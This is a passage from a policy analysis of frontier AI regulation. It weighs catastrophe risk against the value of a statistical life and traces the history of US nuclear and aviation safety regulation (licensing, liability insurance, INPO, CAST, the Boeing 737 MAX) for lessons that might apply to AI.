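A legislature can define a harm without estimating its probability. SB 53, for example, requires the risk to be "material" but doesn't give a minimum probability. Legislators who disagree about how likely the harm is can vote for the same definition and leave others to work out what "material" means.

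US agencies that write detailed rules usually have to compare costs with benefits. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs, while recognizing that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) still requires agencies to assess costs and benefits and to consider not regulating.

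Agencies value avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) currently uses that figure. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

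Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill 1 million Americans, and that a proposed rule would remove the risk entirely. The most that the rule could cost and still be justified by the deaths it prevents depends on the probability of the catastrophe:

| Probability without the rule | Expected deaths | Highest justified cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $14.2 billion |
| 1% | 10,000 | $142 billion |
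| 10% | 100,000 | $1.42 trillion |

The justified cost differs a hundredfold between the first and last rows, while the health department's highest VSL is only about three times its lowest. A disagreement about the probability can therefore matter far more than one about the value of a life.

Few rules would remove a risk completely. A rule that cost $50 billion would have to lower the probability of this catastrophe by about 0.35 percentage points to pay for itself. If the initial risk were 0.1%, no rule could lower it that much. If it were 10%, the rule would only need to prevent about one in 28 of the expected deaths. Two officials could therefore agree that the danger exists and that the rule would reduce it, but disagree about whether to adopt the rule because they estimate the initial risk differently.

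The calculation leaves out injuries, economic damage and the collapse of institutions, so it may understate the benefits of prevention. A VSL based on small personal risks may also be a poor measure of the harm from a million deaths at once.

The government can also change how much these benefits count. A January 2025 order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's cost. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that agencies must now, in effect, compare only costs rather than weigh costs against benefits. As You Sow's *The EPA just valued a human life at $0*, an opinion piece from a campaign group, says that the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped counting the value of lives saved by its air pollution rules. An agency that took the same approach to AI would have little use for a better estimate of the risk. Congress,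 however, can pass a safety law without any such calculation.

### Telling the routes apart

For a law that already exists, the historical record can show which route it followed:

| Route | Who asked for the law | When they asked | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Specialists, often through official advisory bodies | When officials were unsure what to do | A new finding or a crisis had exposed the officials' uncertainty |
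| Political opening | Campaigners or legislators with a proposal ready | During a short burst of public attention | A disaster, an election or a change in public mood |
| Common rule | Companies that already took costly precautions | When caution was losing them business | Less careful competitors had gained ground |
| Burden on competitors | Established companies, perhaps alongside sincere campaigners | When new competitors threatened them | A new company or technology had begun to take their customers |

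The dates of early drafts are especially useful for judging a disaster's role in a law. If a bill stalled for years and then passed soon after a disaster, the disaster probably explains the timing, but not who wrote the provisions or why. If the bill was already about to pass, even the timing may be a coincidence.

Companies that want a common rule may make the same public arguments as companies that want to burden competitors, so the details of the law are better evidence of their motives than their speeches are. An exemption for existing companies suggests that they wanted protection from new ones. Support for strict inspection of their own operations, or for lighter duties on smaller competitors, suggests that they wanted a common rule.

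## How did nuclear power come to be regulated?

Nuclear power in the United States began as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from using atomic energy commercially and created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the country's whole nuclear programme, including its weapons. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies into the industry but required a licence for every reactor. The companies had no existing nuclear power business, so licensing let them do something they had been barred from doing. A licensing law for frontier AI would instead restrict companies that already train and sell models without a licence.

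Agreement about danger had little to do with the 1954 Act. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the regulator's official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010), describes a broad political consensus at the time that the country needed civilian nuclear power, mostly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The Act required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from radiation.

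### Licensing with almost nothing to license

A company that wanted to run a reactor needed approval from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) twice. It first needed a construction permit, which the AEC granted if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could operate the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. After building the plant, the company needed a licence to load fuel and start up. The United States had this system of pre-market approval before any private company owned a power reactor. In 1955 the AEC also drafted a rule for licensing the people who operate reactors. At first the rule applied to four people, who ran a research reactor at a college in North Carolina.

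Regulators had too little experience to write detailed standards, so they judged each design separately. The AEC's staff reviewed every application, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside specialists. Its chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

The AEC was free to overrule that judgment. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a "fast breeder" reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee reported internally that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC issued the permit anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the doubts before starting the reactor. It also refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. One commissioner who voted for the permit said that waiting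 might delay "a very important program".

Experts had more influence over radiation limits. By 1948 the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a group of American specialists with no legal authority, had halved the dose it considered acceptable for workers. The AEC wrote the committee's limits into binding rules that took effect in 1957, and it followed in 1961 after the committee lowered them again. This episode comes closest in this history to the expert route Haas describes, because a recognised profession had already agreed on an answer.

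In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if every American received it. Most radiation specialists thought the risk was far smaller. The AEC nevertheless proposed the next cut in 1971, lowering the permitted releases from plants about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. Two dissenters and a worried public had achieved a larger cut on paper than the profession's consensus had, but it had less effect in practice because most plants already released less than 3% of what the rules allowed.

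### Who would pay for the worst case

The AEC and the nuclear companies agreed that a disastrous accident was very unlikely but possible. WASH-740, a 1957 report by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC, estimated that in the worst case an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage to property. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor. That was far more than they offered any other US industry, but less than 1% of the property damage in the worst case.

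The companies would not go ahead on those terms. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on the Dresden plant, then under construction in Illinois, unless Congress passed an insurance law. Consolidated Edison was willing to finish building its Indian Point plant near New York City but not to load the fuel. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, notes that most utilities stayed out of the market while they couldn't get affordable insurance.

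Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government would cover up to $500 million per accident on top of the private insurance, and the companies would not be liable for anything above the combined $560 million. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a limit so that the industry would not get a "blank check", and he chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. In WASH-740's worst case, the $560 million would have covered 8% of the property damage, with nothing left to compensate for deaths and injuries unless Congress voted more.

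Anderson also used the fact that the industry needed the law to push through licensing reforms. His amendments gave the outside safety committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them to avoid putting the insurance scheme at risk.

Industry agreement about the danger therefore led to protection for the industry and, as part of the bargain, some protection for the public. The companies wanted the government to carry a risk that they took seriously but could not afford. They were not trying to bind careless competitors or burden new ones, so none of the four routes from agreement to law quite fits. General Electric's threat to abandon a half-built plant is better evidence of sincere concern than a signed statement would have been, although it was also a good bargaining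 tactic.

The scheme still exists in a larger form. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes something similar for AI, gives the current amounts:

| Who pays | 1957 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | First $60 million | First $500 million or so |
| Reactor owners collectively | Nothing beyond fees | About the next $13 billion |
| Government | Next $500 million | Losses above that |

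Insurers also became a second set of inspectors. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, explains why they have more influence over safety in nuclear power than in most industries. Serious accidents are too rare for insurers to set prices from past claims, so they model how an accident could happen and send engineers to examine the plants. Because the possible losses are large, they also pool their money through American Nuclear Insurers, which can advise plants and press for stricter regulation without worrying that a competitor will benefit from its work or take its customers. The pool adds a surcharge for plants that its engineers rate poorly, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings. The correlation suggests that the insurers take inspection seriously, but it doesn't show that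 they or the regulator can predict a meltdown.

Trout proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a cap, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Trout thinks raising the cap far above, for example, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. But that sum is about 1% of the COVID-19 estimate that Friedman cites, so the government or the victims would have to bear most of a loss on that scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could demand security measures and transparency in return for covering the largest losses, much as Anderson demanded licensing reforms. Insurers would first need to agree on what they were covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", which is easier to settle for a damaged reactor.

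### An agency that promoted what it policed

The AEC's duties to promote and to regulate nuclear power conflicted from the start. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The conflict worsened in the late 1960s, when utilities rushed to order reactors far larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

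A larger reactor produces more heat after it shuts down. The outside safety committee warned that if the core of a larger reactor melted, it might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. In 1967, an AEC task force accepted that this could happen. From then on, safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which is meant to flood the core with water if a pipe breaks.

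In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran tests on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too different from a real reactor to show that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting what would happen in an accident.

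The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and rushed out interim rules for cooling systems. When news of the tests emerged, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the rules as vague. Scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC then held hearings that began in early 1972, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and led to small but important changes to the rules. Dissent inside the agency improved regulation only after public pressure had brought it into the open.

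In 1956, congressional staff considered separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Critics of nuclear power later made the AEC's double role one of their main arguments. The political opening came with the oil embargo of 1973–74, after which President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. A split therefore appealed both to people who wanted stricter regulation and to people who wanted quicker approvals. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The split is a good example of Kingdon's theory, since supporters attached an existing proposal to a new problem and did not need a nuclear accident to get it passed.

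### Three Mile Island

Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control panel did not clearly show the operators what was happening, and they reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. Around 144,000 people left the area, but the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

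Regulators and the industry had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe, the case they had argued about for years. At Three Mile Island, the cause was a minor mechanical fault that the operators made much worse. The emergency cooling began to work as designed. Experts' broad agreement about which accident to fear had drawn attention away from small failures and human error. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had passed on the information.

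The government had held the power to license nuclear plants since 1954, so the NRC could respond to the disaster without a new licensing law. It used the existing power more strictly. It suspended new operating licences, tightened the requirements for training and testing operators, and expanded its resident inspector programme to at least two inspectors at each site. With some prompting from Congress, it also required utilities to plan how to evacuate people within 10 miles of each plant. After an AI disaster, legislators in a country with no licensing system would have much more to do.

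### An industry that inspects itself

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It called for strict government standards but also said that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. The industry had a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin every company, a shared risk that Rees captures in the title *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

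*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, describes how INPO inspected nuclear plants. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site, where it watched operators respond to simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant's staff learned from mistakes.

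INPO kept the results from the public but shared them with competitors. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, although INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The utilities' mutual insurance company, which covers damage to their own plants, charges less for sites with top INPO ratings. It also requires companies to belong to INPO or show they have equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried to leave.

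INPO's most famous success also shows the limits of its power. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and sent more inspectors, but the owner's response remained inadequate. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. A panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's plan to reopen it, and several senior executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies took INPO more seriously after that. INPO had obtained temporary shutdowns at other plants by persuasion alone, but at Peach Bottom it needed a regulator that could close the plant.

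Some critics think the NRC relied too much on INPO. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted government inspection of its management practices, and how the NRC deferred to INPO's efforts in the mid-1980s. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

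### How much safer the plants became

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission in 2010. In the 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, but by 2010 the average had fallen to zero. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six, and reactors produced about 91% of their maximum possible output, up from 63%.

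It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC introduced new training rules and resident inspectors at about the same time, and a utility also earns more from a plant that rarely shuts down. No group of American plants stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped.

The figures also measure everyday reliability better than the risk of catastrophe. After Three Mile Island, about 100 American reactors ran for roughly 30 years, or about 3,000 reactor-years, without another meltdown. That record is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every ten years across the country. The real rate may be far lower, but we can't conclude that from the absence of meltdowns alone.

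### What the international treaty requires

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, which made one country's reactor safety a concern for its neighbours. In 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. It binds each member state to license its civilian nuclear power plants, ban anyone from running one without a licence, inspect the plants and enforce the rules. Each state must also keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, as the United States had done in 1974.

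The convention leaves the level of safety largely to each state. It sets no numerical limit on risk and provides no international inspectors or penalties. Each state reports on its own plants, and the other members question it at review meetings at least every three years. In 2015 the members considered a Swiss proposal to add a stricter design requirement for new plants, but adopted a declaration that is not legally binding. This process resembles INPO's peer review, except that no authority above the states can close a plant if a government ignores the criticism.

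### What AI researchers take from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that search nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern weapons and arms control. Those on domestic safety are fairly optimistic and borrow several features of nuclear regulation, including a regulator with deep technical expertise, a requirement that developers show risks are below a set level, and compulsory incident reporting.

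*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the reactor licence to AI most directly. Developers would first have to submit a structured argument that a large training run was acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants, and might later need a regulator's approval before starting. Belfield thinks this is practical because frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if developers could train frontier models with much less computing power or on scattered machines.

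The objections Hatz collects to comparing AI with nuclear technology are that AI develops quickly, software is hard to monitor, and private companies dominate a field that governments did not control first. Several writers add that the world has no shared sense of AI's danger comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. That difference matters for arms control, but less for reactor safety. Nine years after Hiroshima, American politicians mainly agreed on the need to build reactors quickly, and they created the licensing system anyway. The government's original monopoly explains the licence better than fear does, and AI regulators would find it the hardest feature of nuclear history to reproduce. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

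INPO attracts interest because companies could copy it without waiting for a legislature. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry bodies can play an important part in reducing AI risk by using companies' expertise. The oil spill commission saw obstacles to copying INPO even in oil, another long-established industry. Nuclear utilities ran a small number of fixed sites with similar technology, while oil companies used varied and changing technology and had secrets to protect from one another. In these respects, AI developers are more like the oil companies. They also lack a licensing authority like the NRC to back up their own inspectors.

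## How did aviation come to be regulated?

Civil aviation began without a licensing authority, which makes it a closer parallel to frontier AI than nuclear power is. Americans built, sold and flew aircraft for more than 20 years before Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Many aviation companies wanted the law. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", although Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate.

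### Why the industry wanted a law

After the First World War, the US government sold thousands of surplus military aircraft cheaply. Pilots known as barnstormers toured the country in them, performing stunts and selling rides. Federal law didn't require pilots to be licensed or aircraft to be inspected, and crashes killed pilots, passengers and spectators. Companies that hoped to sell regular transport had to overcome flying's reputation for danger. Regular flights were dangerous too, and a sixth of the Post Office's airmail pilots died in 1920.

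Insurers first tried to solve the problem without a law. UL's *Safety Takes Flight* describes how their association turned to Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing company. From July 1921 the association's members agreed to insure only aircraft that the company had registered. The company also registered pilots after checking their health, flying history and references. The country had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots in 1921, but only 47 registered over the next four years, and only 11 aircraft earned an airworthiness certificate. Pilots could still fly legally without insurance, so the scheme could do little to restrain careless ones.

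Insurers were losing money as well. *Aircraft Insurance*, a 1928 paper by Sweeney, reports that between 1919 and 1921 some paid out twice as much in claims as they collected in premiums. Most stopped insuring aviation, but some cover was always available because the Travelers company kept selling liability policies. Federal licences later gave insurers a common standard for judging pilots and aircraft. Premiums had fallen by 1928, partly because of the law, but also because flying had grown and more insurers were competing for the business.

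The companies also feared that every state would write its own rules. In 1921 a federal advisory committee had warned of conflicting state laws, but according to Downs the states were slow to act. The industry was therefore mostly trying to prevent conflicts that did not yet exist.

### The Air Commerce Act

Industry support was slow to produce a law. More than 50 executives asked the president for federal leadership in 1921, but several bills failed over the next four years. Downs describes an aviation lobby too divided to agree on common action. In 1925 Congress handed airmail routes to private contractors. This attracted large investors and made some form of regulation hard to avoid.

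A military dispute then made the issue urgent. After a Navy airship crashed in September 1925, General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect and called for new aviation laws. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, partly to keep control of the debate. The board heard 99 witnesses, reported in just over a month and recommended an aviation bureau in the Department of Commerce. A rival House committee recommended much the same (U.S. Naval Institute, 1926).

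Some members of Congress thought federal licensing would take power from the states. Others worried about the cost of airports, the Commerce Secretary's new powers or landowners' rights to the air above their property. Mitchell's allies wanted a single department for military and civil aviation. The compromise limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying but applied the traffic rules to everyone who used the airways.

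Congress's *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made it illegal to fly between states for business in an unregistered aircraft. A registered aircraft also needed an airworthiness certificate and a certified crew. The Secretary of Commerce could demand the design calculations, and could refuse, suspend or revoke a certificate. Violations carried a $500 civil penalty. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history by the present regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), existing operators who applied by the spring of 1927 could carry on as before until July.

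The industry's request was sincere in that companies accepted inspection of their own aircraft and pilots. But the same Act also let the government chart and light air routes and required it to supply weather forecasts, services the companies could not easily have provided themselves. Companies also expected certificates to attract customers who were afraid to fly. AI developers have found plenty of customers without certification, so they have less to gain commercially from government approval.

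### The 1938 Act and protection from competitors

In 1934 the government cancelled all its airmail contracts after a Senate investigation into favouritism towards large airlines. Three years later the industry also faced a safety crisis. Time's *Transport* reports that five major crashes in December and January made them "the grimmest two months in U. S. flying history", and some 200 aviation leaders went to Washington to discuss the causes.

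The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 put safety, routes and fares under one authority. The crashes help explain the interest in safety, but not the control of routes and fares. According to a description quoted by Zink, the Act's main goal was to strengthen air transport through "tight regulation and restriction of new competitors". No new airline joined the major national carriers over the next 40 years, much as Stigler's theory would predict.

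Congress ended this system with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 (Library of Congress, 2022) but kept the safety rules. Flying continued to become safer, which suggests that safety regulation did not depend on protecting established airlines from competition.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the 1958 Act

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A chronology by the FAA (2022) records 65 mid-air collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to expand traffic control.

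The collision fits the idea of a focusing event, but officials were already working on the problem. A House committee had opened hearings on the federal role in aviation five days before the collision. Afterward, spending on air traffic facilities rose from $16 million to $75 million in a year. In May 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended an independent aviation agency. The airlines' trade association endorsed his recommendation that November.

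Two more collisions, both between military jets and airliners, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second collision, and 33 senators were sponsoring it by the following day. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, 94 days after Monroney introduced it. The disasters led Congress to act quickly, and Curtis's earlier report had already given it a proposal to adopt.

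The Act created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency took control of civil and military use of the airspace and took over most of the power to write safety rules. Congress also told it to promote aviation, which gave it the same conflict of duties that had troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress did not try to end this double role until 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

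A safety rule could also serve an airline's financial interests. In 1960 the FAA barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60, partly at the urging of American Airlines' president, according to the agency's own history. The FAA cited the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which grows with age, but an airline could also save money by replacing its most senior pilots.

### How an aircraft wins approval

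A manufacturer today needs several approvals before an airline can carry passengers in a new aircraft:

| Stage | What the FAA examines | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that it meets the safety standards |
| Production certificate | The factory | Show that its quality system can reproduce the approved design |
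| Airworthiness certificate | Each aircraft | Show that it matches the design and is safe to fly |
| Continued airworthiness | Aircraft in service | Report specified failures and defects, and help to correct them |

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which standards apply. The FAA can add special conditions if the design has features that the existing standards do not cover. For large aircraft, one standard requires a catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable", which is conventionally taken to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement. Certifying a new airliner often takes more than five years.

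The FAA continues to regulate aircraft after approving them. If a dangerous defect appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the affected aircraft. Airlines also need their own operating certificates, so a poorly run airline is not entitled to carry passengers just because its aircraft are safe.

A manufacturer can also certify a new version of an aircraft by amending the old type certificate, and many of the unchanged parts can then stay under older standards. This avoids retesting proven designs, but it encourages companies to present a new aircraft as a modest change to an old one.

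### Why competitors share safety data

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system that lets pilots, controllers and others report such incidents.

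NASA receives the reports and removes the names before sharing them. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to admit mistakes that an inspector might never discover, while the FAA can still punish deliberate misconduct.

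Independent accident investigation took longer. The 1926 Act required the Commerce Department to publish the causes of accidents, but Johnson, writing about the 1931 crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne, says the department's aviation branch kept its findings secret. The branch also had to investigate accidents that its own decisions might have helped to cause. In 1938 Congress created a separate Air Safety Board, which lasted only two years. The National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can recommend changes but can't impose them, and people suing for damages can't use its accident reports as evidence. Witnesses therefore have less reason to fear that its conclusions will cost their company money.

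The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions. According to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007), it followed two official commissions, one of which set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. CAST's analysts use accident and incident data to identify the largest dangers and choose the most useful remedies, which airlines then adopt voluntarily.

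The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". One of those regulations required airlines to install improved terrain warning systems by 2005. The 83% figure therefore does not measure what CAST, a voluntary programme, achieved alone.

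It also uses a different measure from the original target, which was fatal accidents per million flight hours, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in "full planeload equivalents", in which a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and one that kills half counts as 0.5. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents over 23 years, which add up to only 13.9 full planeload equivalents, or about 0.6 a year. With numbers this small, one crash can noticeably change the trend. The chosen decade ended shortly before a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009.

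Flying was becoming safer anyway. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. If the US risk would have halved without CAST, an 83% fall would still mean a further cut of two-thirds in the remaining risk. That is a large improvement, but the new rules and aircraft would have contributed to it as well as CAST.

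Flying magazine's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) with a 74% fall in the airline fatal accident rate, but finds no significant improvement from a similar committee for general aviation, which includes most private flying. Airlines can apply a recommendation through their safety departments, recorded flight data and regular training, but a private pilot may have none of these.

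Sharing data also does little good if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 times since October 2021 that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had the data to recognise the danger but had not moved the helicopter route.

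Simpson and colleagues draw half of their lessons for AI industry groups from aviation. Airlines and manufacturers, like the nuclear utilities in INPO, share data under a regulator that can stop them from operating, but frontier AI developers have no such regulator.

### Manufacturers' employees as inspectors

The government has never checked every part of every aircraft itself. The 1926 Act already let it accept reports from manufacturers' qualified employees. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, a manufacturer can run an authorised unit in which its own employees approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf.

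Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

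In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a correction. That December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The MAX kept flying, and in March 2019 one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

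In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A House committee found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but that none of them told the agency. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

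Delegation still has a reasonable defence. The engineers who design a system usually understand it best, and the FAA said in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. European regulators also rely on approved company organisations. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary supported keeping delegation in 2020, and airline deaths had fallen for decades while some version of delegation was in place. Boeing withheld information from the FAA, so additional government engineers might have been misled too, but they would have had more chances to ask how pilots would react to a false sensor reading.

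Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people who act on its behalf at large manufacturers, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

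The reforms did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert review required by the Act found that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns. A month earlier a panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts needed to secure the panel. The FAA limited MAX production in response. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and it returned only part of that power in September 2025. An AI regulator could delegate testing to developers in the same way, but it would need enough expertise to challenge their conclusions and the power to take the work back.

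### How the rules cross borders

Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, creating the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Governments set common standards through ICAO and must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. An airline can therefore fly to many countries without asking each one to recertify its aircraft. A government that can't meet a standard may declare that its own rules differ. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, but it cannot revoke their airlines' certificates.

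Other countries can apply more pressure by restricting access to their markets. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines can't add new services to the United States, although they can usually keep existing ones under closer inspection. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. The European Union goes further by banning some airlines outright.

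This system depends on trust in the regulator that issues the first approval. China grounded the MAX in March 2019, two days before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again in January 2021.

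## How did medicines come to be regulated?

Until 1938, American companies could sell most new medicines without showing that they were safe, and until 1962 they could do so without showing that the medicines worked. Congress introduced each requirement within months of news of a drug disaster. Both times a reform bill was already before Congress, but the final law differed somewhat from what reformers had first proposed.

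### A law about labels

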